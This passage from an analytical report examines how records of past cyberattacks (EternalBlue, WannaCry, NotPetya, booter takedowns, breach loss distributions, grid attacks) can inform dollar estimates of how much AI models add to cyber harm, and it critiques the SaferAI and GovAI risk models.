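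If patches were the main obstacle for attackers after the leak, AI could increase harm more than the leak did. A model that finds unknown flaws would give attackers time to exploit them before a patch exists, and could do so repeatedly. But defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first, which might shorten that time.

Some evidence also suggests that attackers lack the will to release worms. Someone other than a known state group may have built the EternalRocks worm, but its author gave it no destructive component and shut it down within weeks, after press attention. Criminal gangs have good reasons to avoid worms. The gang behind Conficker, which infected about 10 million machines in 2008, never used them for a major attack because the worm had attracted so much attention. WannaCry brought in only about $250,000 in ransoms, while North Korea later stole up to $1.5 billion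 from a single cryptocurrency exchange. If attackers mostly don't want to release worms, making them easier to release will add little harm.

One leak isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Suppose 50,000 professional hackers could have used the tools. If one in 1,000 was willing, 50 people might have tried. If each had a 6% chance of success, all 50 would fail only about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰), so their true chances were probably lower than 6%. But if only one in 10,000 was willing, five people might have tried, and all five would fail about 5% of the time even if each had a 45% chance of success. The absence of other major worms is therefore strong evidence of low skill only if many hackers were willing to try.

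### What does an elite exploit cost to make?

Nobody outside the NSA knows what EternalBlue cost. Halstead and Righetti estimate it from the reported development time of about a year, assuming a team of one, three or five people:

cost = number of people × $130,000 salary × 1.4 for overheads

This gives $182,000, $546,000 or $910,000 in 2012 dollars, and about 40% more in today's dollars. These estimates leave out failed attempts to find other flaws. Better security has also made the work harder since then. EternalBlue was a single exploit, but an attacker today would probably need to chain three or four together for the same result.

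For elite exploits in general, Halstead and Righetti give a range of $100,000 to $1 million in some places and $100,000 to $10 million in others. They compare these costs with the budgets in a scale of *operational capacity* (OC) from the RAND Corporation, which has five levels:

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Exploit cost of $100,000 to $10 million, as a multiple of the budget |
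|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person, several days | $1,000 | 100 to 10,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 10 to 1,000 |
| OC3 | Well-known criminal gang | Ten people, several months | $1 million | 0.1 to 10 |
| OC4 | State such as North Korea or Iran | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 0.01 to 1 |
| OC5 | Leading state such as the US or China | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | 0.0001 to 0.01 |

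On this comparison, states can afford an elite exploit but individuals can't. It's unclear whether gangs at OC3 can, because they could pay $1 million for one but not $10 million. Whether the 100 to 1,000 groups at that level can already afford one therefore depends on which of GovAI's two ranges is right. If they can, AI adds less to their capabilities.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the estimated cost of EternalBlue consists entirely of salaries and overheads, and a lone hacker doesn't pay himself a salary. If one analyst could have done the job in a year, a hobbyist would have needed a free year and the skill of an NSA analyst, rather than $182,000 in cash. AI could remove much of the need for that time and skill for the price of a subscription, even if the hobbyist's budget stayed the same. A forecaster who measures uplift only as money saved could miss this.

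Evidence from actual attacks supports the view that elite exploits have been out of individuals' reach. Halstead and Righetti had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort through 287 previously unknown flaws that Google's researchers listed as used in attacks since 2020. It identified four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025. Nearly all came from states or commercial spyware companies, and none came from a hobbyist or an ordinary professional. Nobody has independently checked the sorting, and the list can't include exploits that attackers still use in secret.

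One of the nine cases also concerns attackers' willingness to use the means they have. In 2021 Chinese state hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software to attack tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft judged that a worm could exploit the flaws, but no major worm followed. Attackers with an elite exploit often prefer to use it for something other than a worm, such as spying.

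### What can a forecaster learn from exploit prices?

Prices are easier to find than costs. Apple offers $100,000 to $1 million to researchers who report an elite-style flaw in one of its recent devices. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million or more. Halstead and Righetti give the maximum as $7 million in one place and $9 million in another. Spyware companies charge $100,000 to $800,000 for each phone they infect. A basic package covers 10 to 20 phones, so one customer might pay $1 million to $16 million. Halstead and Righetti conclude that an elite exploit is worth around $10 million.

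High prices are good evidence of scarcity. If even 1% of the million hobbyists could build elite exploits, there would be 10,000 potential sellers and prices would collapse. Some governments buy exploits, which also suggests that they find them hard to make. In 2016 Google offered a first prize of $200,000 for a way to take over an Android phone knowing only its phone number and email address, and after six months it had received no valid entry.

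But an exploit's price may be far higher than its development cost. Halstead and Righetti treat the price as a ceiling on the cost, since sellers wouldn't knowingly work at a loss. Their upper figure of $10 million for development probably comes from prices, which would explain why it is so far above their own EternalBlue calculation.

An exploit's price can also understate its value. A buyer often can't test an exploit before paying, because a seller who hands it over for testing has given it away. Bad exploits therefore drive down the price of good ones. In an extreme case, the Shadow Brokers asked for $560 million for their stolen tools in 2016 and received bids of about $1,000. They hadn't announced that they had EternalBlue, losing bidders wouldn't get their money back, and any buyer would have attracted police attention. The tools helped cause billions of dollars in damage a few months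 later, so a forecaster who relied on the bids would have wrongly judged them nearly worthless.

Changes in exploit prices are ambiguous too. One broker's top offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to at least $7 million. Better security may have made exploits harder to find, but cryptocurrency and the spread of software have also made successful attacks more profitable. A sharp fall in prices would be more informative because it could be an early sign that AI had made exploits easier to build, though it would not account for exploits that people built to use rather than sell.

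### Would lone hackers release a worm if they could?

The best evidence that individuals might release destructive worms comes from a time when worms were easy to make. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023, and 13 of them appeared from 1999 to 2004. They confidently attribute three of the 13 to individuals (Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser) and tentatively attribute five more. A group of Indian hackers made another, and the makers of the remaining four are unknown. Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine destructive worm attacks by individuals in this period, or one every 8 to 18 months.

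The worm writers' motives varied. ILOVEYOU's author apparently wanted to prove his skill, and police suspected the same of Sasser's author. Melissa's creator said the damage was an accident. Only two of the 13 worms, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, were designed to damage data. Most of the others did harm by clogging networks or hijacking computers to send spam. So the old worms are good evidence that individuals will cause large-scale disruption, but weaker evidence that they will destroy data.

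A small share of willing people is enough, however, when so many could try. If each of N hackers has a probability p of being willing in a given year, then:

chance that at least one is willing = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of a million hobbyists has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If each has a one-in-200,000 chance, it is more than 99%. For 30 states with the same one-in-200,000 chance each, it is about 0.015%. Extending a capability from states to hobbyists could therefore matter even if nearly all hobbyists are harmless.

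One objection is that defences have improved. Most of the early worms spread by email, and by 2004 Microsoft's filters were stopping more than 90% of unwanted messages. When Microsoft made updates the default in Windows XP that year, the share of users with an up-to-date system rose from 5% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti reply that better defences explain why individuals could no longer release major worms, but not why they would stop wanting to. If they are right, the decline after 2004 reflects a fall in capability, which AI could reverse.

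This reply is mostly right, but willingness to attack also depends on the effort required. Calleja and colleagues, whose 2018 estimates Halstead and Righetti use, estimated that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks of work and Sasser two person-months. WannaCry and NotPetya probably took at least a person-year of work by people with state-level skill, including work on the exploits. Someone who would spend two weeks showing off might not spend a year on it, particularly now that a skilled hacker can earn more from extortion. The old rate of attacks is a reasonable guide to willingness only if AI brings the effort back down to weeks.

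### What happened when attack tools spread, or disappeared?

Two other expansions of attackers' means are well known but hard to measure. Mirai was malicious software that hijacked cameras and home routers to flood websites with traffic. Its creator published the source code in late September 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues' 2017 study *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* found that infections peaked at about 600,000 devices that November. But by then attackers had added a way to infect another type of router, so the published code doesn't account for the whole increase. The study counted infections and attacks but didn't measure victims' losses.

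Ransomware sold as a service has no clear starting date. Developers gradually began supplying the software to other criminals for a share of the ransoms, so those criminals no longer had to write their own. Over the same years, cryptocurrency made ransoms easier to collect, and nobody has a consistent series of loss data that could separate the two effects.

Better evidence comes from cases where police took attack tools away. Sites called booters let customers with little skill flood a website or home connection with traffic, typically for five to ten minutes, for as little as a few dollars a month. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating, and police seized 13 more the following May. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared attack records from before and after the seizures,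 using several independent datasets with tens of millions of entries in total.

The first wave of site seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the second had almost no effect. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. All of the sites seized in the second wave came back, typically within two days. The new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old sites, so customers didn't simply move to the new ones. Attack numbers still recovered within about six weeks. A 20% to 40% cut that lasts six weeks prevents 2% to 5% of a year's attacks.

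Earlier interventions had similarly brief effects. *Booting the booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, applied a regression model for counts to five years of attack data and found that widespread arrests and takedowns, the closure of a hacking forum's booter section and police advertising all worked. The advertising has the clearest comparison because it ran only in Britain. For six months from December 2017, the police paid for search adverts warning that booter attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, and that the effect vanished soon after the adverts ended.

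Researchers disagree about the effect of seizing 15 booter addresses in December 2018. Vu and colleagues report that attacks fell significantly for a few weeks. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports no improvement for victims, since many other booters remained and the machines that sent the traffic were probably still online. One seized service had already registered a spare address, which became one of the world's million most popular sites within three days.

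If one company restricts its AI model and criminals can switch to a similar one, the restriction may reduce harm for only a few weeks. An estimate of the harm one model adds should therefore count only the harm attackers couldn't have done with the next best tool. Losing a tool isn't exactly the reverse of gaining one, because people who lose a tool already know how to use it and where to look for another, while people who gain a new one have to learn.

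The booter studies also measure the number of attacks, which can change very differently from their total cost. Suppose booters carry out 100,000 attacks a year on gamers, costing $20 each, and 1,000 on businesses, costing $50,000 each. A takedown that prevents 40% of the attacks on gamers and none of those on businesses reduces the number of attacks by almost 40% but their total cost by only 1.5%. In *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, Vu and colleagues say it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers. The average attack would then probably do more harm, and a forecaster who multiplied the new number of attacks by the old average cost would underestimate the total.

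## What can the records say about attacks larger than any so far?

NotPetya caused roughly $10 billion in damage, the most of any attack with a defensible estimate. A forecaster estimating the chance of a $100 billion attack therefore has no past cases to count. They can extrapolate from the pattern in smaller losses, which gives a frequency but doesn't explain how such an attack would happen. They can also describe an attack that could do that much damage and add up its costs, but this doesn't show how likely the attack is.

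### How quickly do large losses get rarer?

Researchers often describe heavy tails with the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds an amount x is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here m is the smallest loss the formula covers, and a is the tail exponent. A loss ten times as large is 10^a times as rare, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Suppose an attack costing $10 billion or more comes once in 20 years:

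| Tail exponent | $100 billion or more | $1 trillion or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Once in 320 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 1.0 | Once in 200 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| 0.8 | Once in 130 years | Once in 800 years |
| 0.6 | Once in 80 years | Once in 320 years |

Lowering the exponent from 1.2 to 0.8 raises the chance of a $100 billion attack in the next decade from about 3% to 8%. Many decisions could still be made with that much uncertainty.

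The average loss is harder to estimate. When the exponent a is above 1, the average of all losses above m is m × a/(a − 1). If m is $10 billion, the average is $60 billion for an exponent of 1.2, $110 billion for 1.1 and $210 billion for 1.05. An error of 0.05 in the exponent can therefore nearly double the average.

When a is 1 or less, the average loss has no finite limit. Losses ten times as large are only 10^a times as rare, so each tenfold step in size adds 0.63 times as much to the average as the step before if a is 1.2, but 1.6 times as much if a is 0.8. The total is finite in the first case and grows without limit in the second, where the average of past losses keeps rising as the record gets longer. When a is 0.8, the average of 1,000 losses is typically about 1.8 times the average of 100.

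Real losses have a ceiling, since attackers can't destroy more than exists, but the forecast depends on where that ceiling is, and records of smaller losses don't show this. If the exponent is 0.8 and an attack costing at least $10 billion happens once every 20 years, the expected yearly loss from such attacks is $1.4 billion with a ceiling of $100 billion per attack, $3.1 billion with a ceiling of $1 trillion, and $6 billion with a ceiling of $10 trillion.

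### Are the tails of cyber losses really that heavy?

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal records lost in a breach. With an exponent of 0.7, the largest breach should account for about 30% of all records ever lost, however many breaches there have been.

Two later studies of public breach lists disagree about the shape of the tail and whether it is getting heavier. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, fitted a Pareto distribution with a maximum size to 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records. The exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, so large breaches were getting larger. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 American breaches of all sizes.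 They rejected all of them, including the Pareto, except the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. They found no growth in the size or number of breaches.

The choice of distribution matters because a log-normal tail gets steadily thinner further out, so its average is always finite. Edwards and colleagues' evidence on which distribution fits is weaker than it looks, because a curve fitted to breaches of every size mostly reflects the small ones. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, breaches of more than 50,000 records were under 10% of all incidents but contained over 99% of the lost records, and Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that the largest breaches don't fit their own curve well. The claim that the tail is getting heavier isn't secure either, because the fall in the exponent was only just statistically significant and almost 40% of the incidents in the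 data had no known size.

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette returned to the dispute with newer data in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019). They found exponents of 0.3 to 0.4 for hacking after 2015, but couldn't distinguish a log-normal distribution from a Pareto with a maximum. Both distributions fit the breaches so far and differ mainly in their predictions about larger ones.

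The 2015 paper estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and forecast that this maximum would grow by half in five years. But in December 2016 Yahoo disclosed that attackers had taken data from more than a billion accounts. The 2019 paper put the maximum in the tens of billions. A maximum estimated from past breaches is usually just above the largest one so far, so it is of little use for predicting a larger one.

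Forecasting harm in dollars requires a tail exponent for cost, and converting records into dollars can move the exponent from below 1 to above it. If the exponent for records is a, and cost rises with the number of records to the power b, the exponent for cost is a/b. The 2019 paper cites an estimate of 0.76 for b, from Ponemon's data on moderate-sized breaches. Verizon's curve, on which ten times the records cost 2.7 times as much, implies about 0.43. Maillart and Sornette's exponent of 0.7 for records then becomes 0.9 with the first value of b, which gives no finite average cost, or 1.6 with the second, which gives a finite one. Edwards and colleagues had the same difficulty when they applied two cost models to a single forecast of breaches, projecting a three-year cost of $4 billion with one and $179 billion with the other.

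Studies based on monetary losses disagree less, but their exponents still fall on both sides of 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites two studies that estimated the exponent for cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found exponents below 1 for most industries and types of incident. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used a database of cybercrime complaints, 87% of them about fraud, and its results imply an exponent of about 1.24. This thinner tail is unsurprising, since ordinary fraud victims can lose only what they have.

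*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) shows how much extrapolations from one dataset can vary. In its database, 5% of losses exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. The first two figures imply a power-law exponent of 0.55, and the last two imply 0.92. If the exponent above $1 billion is 0.55, one loss in 7,500 would exceed $100 billion. If it is 0.92, one in 40,000 would. A log-normal curve through the 5% and 0.17% points gives one in 80,000.

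Even a tenfold range may be too narrow, because these studies mostly measure what one organisation lost. Very few companies could lose $100 billion, so an attack that costly would almost certainly hit thousands of organisations that share a weakness. Data on separate incidents contain little information about how often that happens, and Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette exclude such catastrophes from their analysis.

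Fitting a tail to the catastrophes themselves doesn't work either, because there are too few of them. The two 2017 worms, which cost $1 billion and $10 billion, give an exponent of 0.87 for losses above $1 billion, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.4. Johansmeyer's 24 events would narrow the interval to about 0.4 either side of the estimate, if their costs were accurate. Distinguishing an exponent of 0.8 from one of 1.2 with any confidence would take about 100 catastrophes.

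### How much worse could the 2017 worms have been?

Halstead and Righetti instead estimate what worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya would have cost in 2017. They imagine a WannaCry with no kill switch and a NotPetya built to spread worldwide.

Halstead and Righetti base one estimate on a Ukrainian official's claim that NotPetya destroyed 5% of the country's computers. The same share of the world's 2 billion computers is 100 million. They assume that each costs $500 to replace and report a total of $25 billion, but replacing 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. Both figures leave out the business that victims lose while their computers are down.

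A second estimate takes the 0.5% of GDP that Ukraine's finance minister claimed the country lost and applies it to world output of $81.7 trillion, which gives $408 billion. With Johansmeyer's lower guess of $200 million for Ukraine's loss, the same method gives about $146 billion. Both figures depend on every country losing as large a share of GDP as Ukraine, where the worm entered through widely used tax software.

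The third estimate assumes that WannaCry kept doubling. It had infected about 230,000 machines in seven hours, and the number was doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. Without the patch, about 400 million were vulnerable. At that pace, and with damage rising in step with infections, the total grows quickly:

| Further hours of spread | Infections | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion |
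| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

(Halstead and Righetti's summary gives the top of this range as $3 trillion.) The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were 1.5 hours rather than 1.2, the worm would infect about 90 million machines in 13 hours instead of more than 400 million.

The model fails mainly because it assumes nobody tries to stop the worm. Halstead and Righetti point out that a worm slows as it runs out of machines to infect, so its spread follows an S-shaped curve. But this slowdown alone doesn't help much. On a standard S-curve with the same starting speed, the worm would still reach half of the 400 million machines after 13 hours and 90% after 17. Machines escape infection because defenders have those hours to disconnect computers and install the patch.

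Attackers could reduce that time by having the worm spread quietly and do its damage later, although such a worm would be harder to write. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the defenders' response makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. They also doubt that damage rises in proportion to infections. A company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the other 90% costs it less per computer. Their "subjective guess" is that this makes even $100 billion less plausible.

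Halstead and Righetti compare their estimates with three scenarios that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2019. In each, a malicious email infects one employee's computer, spreads through the company's network and forwards itself to everyone in the victims' address books. It encrypts between 30 million and 73 million computers and costs the world $85 billion, $159 billion or $193 billion. That is about $2,700 per computer, much less than Halstead and Righetti's figures for the real worms. For 2017, they settle on damage on the order of $100 billion. Security has improved since then, so they use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a worm today.

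The $150 billion figure is a reasonable order of magnitude, but it is better read as a high estimate than as a limit. Most of the support for it comes from Lloyd's. Halstead and Righetti's own models range from $6 billion to trillions, and they used judgement to adjust the high results down. The Lloyd's figures can't be fully checked, because Halstead and Righetti couldn't tell how Lloyd's estimated the length of the business interruption or the losses passed on to other firms. Lloyd's assumes that a worm infects 10% to 20% of the computers in most affected companies, but NotPetya reached 90% of them at one Ukrainian bank. In the mildest scenario, cleaning up computers accounts for only a tenth of the damage. If that ratio held for the 100 million destroyed computers, their $50 billion replacement cost would imply total damage of around $500 billion.

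### A grid attack four orders of magnitude beyond the record

The gap between the largest recorded attack and a catastrophic one is far greater for the US power grid. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), a GovAI report, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that $100 billion in damage would require a week-long blackout for around 100 million people, roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded grid attack.

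In the best-known case, attackers opened breakers at more than 50 Ukrainian substations in December 2015 and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). OT Security Notes (2026) reports that the outages lasted one to six hours, which makes at most 1.35 million customer-hours. If 100 million people lost power for a week, the total would be 16.8 billion person-hours, or about 12,000 times as much. The ratio would be somewhat lower if each customer were counted as several people, and higher if the Ukrainian outages averaged less than six hours.

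Pareto extrapolation is close to useless this far beyond the recorded attacks. Suppose an attack like the Ukrainian one happens once a decade. One 10,000 times as disruptive would then happen about once in 16,000 years if the exponent is 0.8, or once in 630,000 years if it is 1.2. These estimates differ by a factor of 40, compared with 2.5 for an attack only 10 times as disruptive. Both also treat attacks as draws from a fixed distribution, when the largest ones depend on whether a government decides to go to war.

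Van der Merwe therefore looks at what the attack would require. The attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout and then keep the power from coming back. He finds no single technical obstacle on either path comparable to the elite exploit that a worm needs. The main constraint is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

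This makes the scenario less useful to an AI company. A model that let low-skilled attackers carry out such an operation would probably pose more serious risks elsewhere. Leading states may already be able to carry one out, but fear retaliation. Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at grid attacks, and that $10 billion attacks, which look "qualitatively easier", may be more useful. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives related reasons for the thin record on cyberattacks in general, namely that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts to run them at scale.

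Recent events haven't added a catastrophic attack to the records. In July 2026 an attack shut a British power plant for four days, but the disruption stayed local, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. The shutdown lasted much longer than the Ukrainian outages, so duration alone is a poor measure of how close an attack came to catastrophe.

An older scenario from Lloyd's shows how uncertain the cost of a blackout is even when its extent is specified. Attackers damage 50 generators and cut power to 93 million people in 15 states, almost as many people as in van der Merwe's scenario. SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insurance* puts the damage at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, at least 2.4 times his figure. Fortune (2015) reports that Lloyd's used a benchmark frequency of once in 200 years. At that frequency, the expected loss would be about $1.2 billion to $5 billion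 a year, but no history of similar attacks supports the frequency.

### Can accidents stand in for the missing attacks?

Accidents can help estimate the cost of an outage. In August 2003 a blackout that began with a fault in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people, some 40 million of them American. A joint US-Canadian task force put the American cost at $4 billion to $10 billion, or $100 to $250 for each American affected. Most had power again within a day or two. At the same daily rate, a week without power for 100 million people would cost roughly $35 billion to $175 billion in 2003 prices. This supports van der Merwe's $100 billion as an order of magnitude. A week-long outage could cost more per day, though, as hospitals and water companies run out of fuel for their generators.

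The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 offers a similar check for worms. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. That is at least $635 per crashed computer, since the estimate omits all other victims. At that rate, the mildest Lloyd's worm scenario, with 30 million computers, would cost $19 billion rather than $85 billion. But the outage destroyed no data, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, so a worm that wiped files should cost considerably more per computer.

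Accidents are much less useful for estimating how often attacks will happen. Attackers, unlike equipment failures, can choose the most damaging target and strike again while engineers are repairing it. UK Construction Media's *Power outtage trivial compared to directed cyberattack* describes an accidental failure of two generators that cut power to about a million people in England and Wales for two hours. Edward Oughton, an infrastructure researcher, warned that outages from an attack could last significantly longer. But an attacker also has to get in unnoticed and overcome defenders, which a faulty update doesn't. Counting accidents as attacks could therefore make the estimated frequency too high or too low.

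The choice of accident can also determine the result. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of a scenario in which an AI system paralyses American infrastructure. It does this by scaling the costs of two hurricanes, Sandy and Maria, up to the whole country. One hurricane gives $1.28 trillion and the other $25.4 trillion. The paper averages them to $13.3 trillion, which mostly reflects the higher figure. Even the lower figure may be a poor guide, because hurricanes destroy houses and roads and software failures rarely do.

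Near misses are more promising than accidents for estimating how often larger attacks might happen. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette recommend studying near misses, as the nuclear industry does, because people who analyse only costs tend to overlook them. A record of worms that did little harm, such as EternalRocks, would show how often attackers already complete most of the steps towards a catastrophe.

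## How have published AI risk models used the records?

Two published risk models, one from SaferAI and one from GovAI, use records of past attacks to estimate in dollars how much AI adds to cyber harm. A framework from Google DeepMind uses past incidents only to decide which attacks to study. Each gets part of what it needs from records and the rest from *expert elicitation*, in which researchers ask specialists to estimate numbers that no dataset contains, usually with a range around each one. A final figure doesn't show which parts came from records and which from experts, so the best way to judge it is to trace the calculation from its sources.

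*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's four-factor method to nine kinds of attack. The least capable attacker is an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments, and the most capable is a leading state engaged in espionage. The other seven kinds of attack are stealing data, selling stolen passwords, flooding websites with traffic, using ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotaging small and large infrastructure.

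For each scenario, the SaferAI team built a baseline from threat reports, government data, vendors' surveys and case studies. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed it, and the team usually accepted the expert's corrections. The team acknowledges that a reviewer who sees a finished model may stay close to its numbers, so the review gives weaker support than an independent estimate would.

### From ransomware records to a baseline

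Murray and colleagues publish one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are "affiliates", gangs of about ten people who use ransomware that another group sells as a service. They break in through a known flaw in an internet-facing system, copy the firm's data and lock its files. They then demand money to unlock the files and keep the data private.

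| Input | Value | What comes from records | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 700 | The LockBit group had about 190 | 150 for each of three groups, 50 for each of five more |
| Affiliates that are ten-person gangs | 200 | Nothing | About a third |
| Gangs that attack firms of this size | 80 | Sizes of past victims | 40% |
| Gangs that both steal and lock data | 32 | Published shares from 30% to 96% | The choice of 40% |
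| Gangs that break in through a software flaw | 10 | 29% of attacks in a survey | Treating a share of attacks as a share of gangs |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | Successful attacks per affiliate | Staff time, motivation and the final choice |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Almost nothing | Nine estimates, one for each step that can fail |
| Ransom per success | $165,000 | A typical payment of $106,000; 30% of victims pay | Scaling the typical payment up to a mean of $550,000 |
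| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $638,000 in a survey | Rounding |

The inputs multiply to a yearly total:

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $815,000 = $104 million

(Murray and colleagues report $102 million, because they round the damage to $0.8 million.)

Only the recovery cost comes almost directly from a record, a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos. That cost makes up 80% of the damage per attack, so the baseline depends heavily on one vendor's survey. Sophos asked firms about their most significant attack, which probably makes the figure too high for an ordinary attack. Sophos's figures also vary a lot from year to year. In 2024, firms with $10 million to $50 million in revenue reported recovery costs of $1.5 million, more than twice the 2025 figure for firms of roughly the same size.

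The number of gangs could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Murray and colleagues found evidence of about 80 groups that supply ransomware to others, but counted the affiliates of only eight. If the other 72 had ten affiliates each, the total would double from 700 to about 1,400, and so would the baseline. The 40% share for gangs that both steal and lock data is also low compared with reports that 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involve data theft, although some of those cases involve theft alone. A share of 90% would give 21 gangs instead of ten.

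The chance of success is the least documented factor. Murray and colleagues give attackers a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running their software without the victim's defences stopping it, and a 70% chance of gaining administrator access. They found no published success rate for break-ins of this kind. For some other steps, they cite statistics such as the share of companies that use monitoring software, but these don't measure how often attackers get past that software.

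The records give better evidence of how many attacks succeed. LockBit had more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three a year for each affiliate, and other sources suggest four to six. Murray and colleagues treat an affiliate as one person in this step, so they multiply the yearly figure by ten to get about 35 successes a year for a gang. They then divide by an assumed success rate of 10% to get 350 attempts. But when they count attackers, they define an affiliate as a whole gang, which would mean only three to six successes a year for each gang.

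The final figures, 200 attempts with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt, give about 13 successes per gang. With three to six successes per gang, the baseline would be $24 million to $49 million a year, and with 35 it would be $285 million. The true baseline is probably between these low and high estimates, because LockBit's affiliates presumably included both individuals and gangs.

Calculating the baseline requires only the number of successful attacks and the damage from each. Murray and colleagues also need separate estimates of attempts and success rate because AI may change one much more than the other. But the record constrains only the product of the two. If attempts are twice as common as assumed and succeed half as often, the baseline stays the same, but the maximum factor by which AI could raise the success rate doubles.

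Murray and colleagues compare one result with an outside record. The ten gangs in their model collect about $20 million a year in ransoms and contain 100 of an estimated 3,000 people working as affiliates. If all 3,000 collected ransoms at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis counted for 2024. This comparison is useful support for the ransom figure but provides little evidence about recovery costs. The estimate of 3,000 people also comes from the same assumed 700 affiliates.

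### From benchmark scores to added harm

Murray and colleagues estimate uplift from scores on two *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks for measuring what AI models can do. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws, which a model must find, exploit or repair. An estimator sees the hardest task that a hypothetical model can complete and judges what each factor would be if attackers had that model.

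They do this for two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level represents AI as of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and a coding tool running OpenAI's o3 model solved 12.5% of one BountyBench task set. The "saturated" level represents a model that can reliably complete every task in both benchmarks.

The published figures for the ransomware scenario come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Murray and colleagues asked to imitate five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

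| Factor | Baseline | State of the art, October 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Harm per year | $104 million | $260 million | $590 million |
| Harm multiplier | 1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The chances of success, damages and totals in the two AI columns come from multiplying the published most likely values of the inputs, as Murray and colleagues did for their baseline. They warn that combining most likely values this way is statistically unsound, so the multipliers are rough, but all three columns use the same method.

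In Murray and colleagues' 100,000 random simulations, the most common total was $103 million for state-of-the-art AI and $196 million for saturated benchmarks. Comparing $103 million with the $102 million baseline would wrongly suggest that AI added almost nothing. The simulations produced many small totals and a few huge ones, so the most common total is far below the average. For the same reason, the most common chance of success with AI was 1.6%, which would imply that AI made attackers a quarter as likely to succeed.

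Dividing the average simulated harm with AI by the average simulated harm without it gives a fair comparison, and Murray and colleagues do this in their uplift charts. A forecaster who takes the baseline from one table and the uplifted figure from another can miss AI's effect entirely.

The link between benchmarks and crime is also weak in places. Murray and colleagues use Cybench to predict how often victims pay a ransom, mainly because some of its puzzles involve encryption. They say neither benchmark is ideal for this, and that ransom size may have little to do with either. The scenario with the largest uplift at the October 2025 level was invoice fraud by email, which depends on deceiving people, an ability neither benchmark tests. The simulated experts said AI could help write personalised messages and research targets, which is plausible, but the benchmark scores are hardly evidence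 for it.

### What nine human experts added

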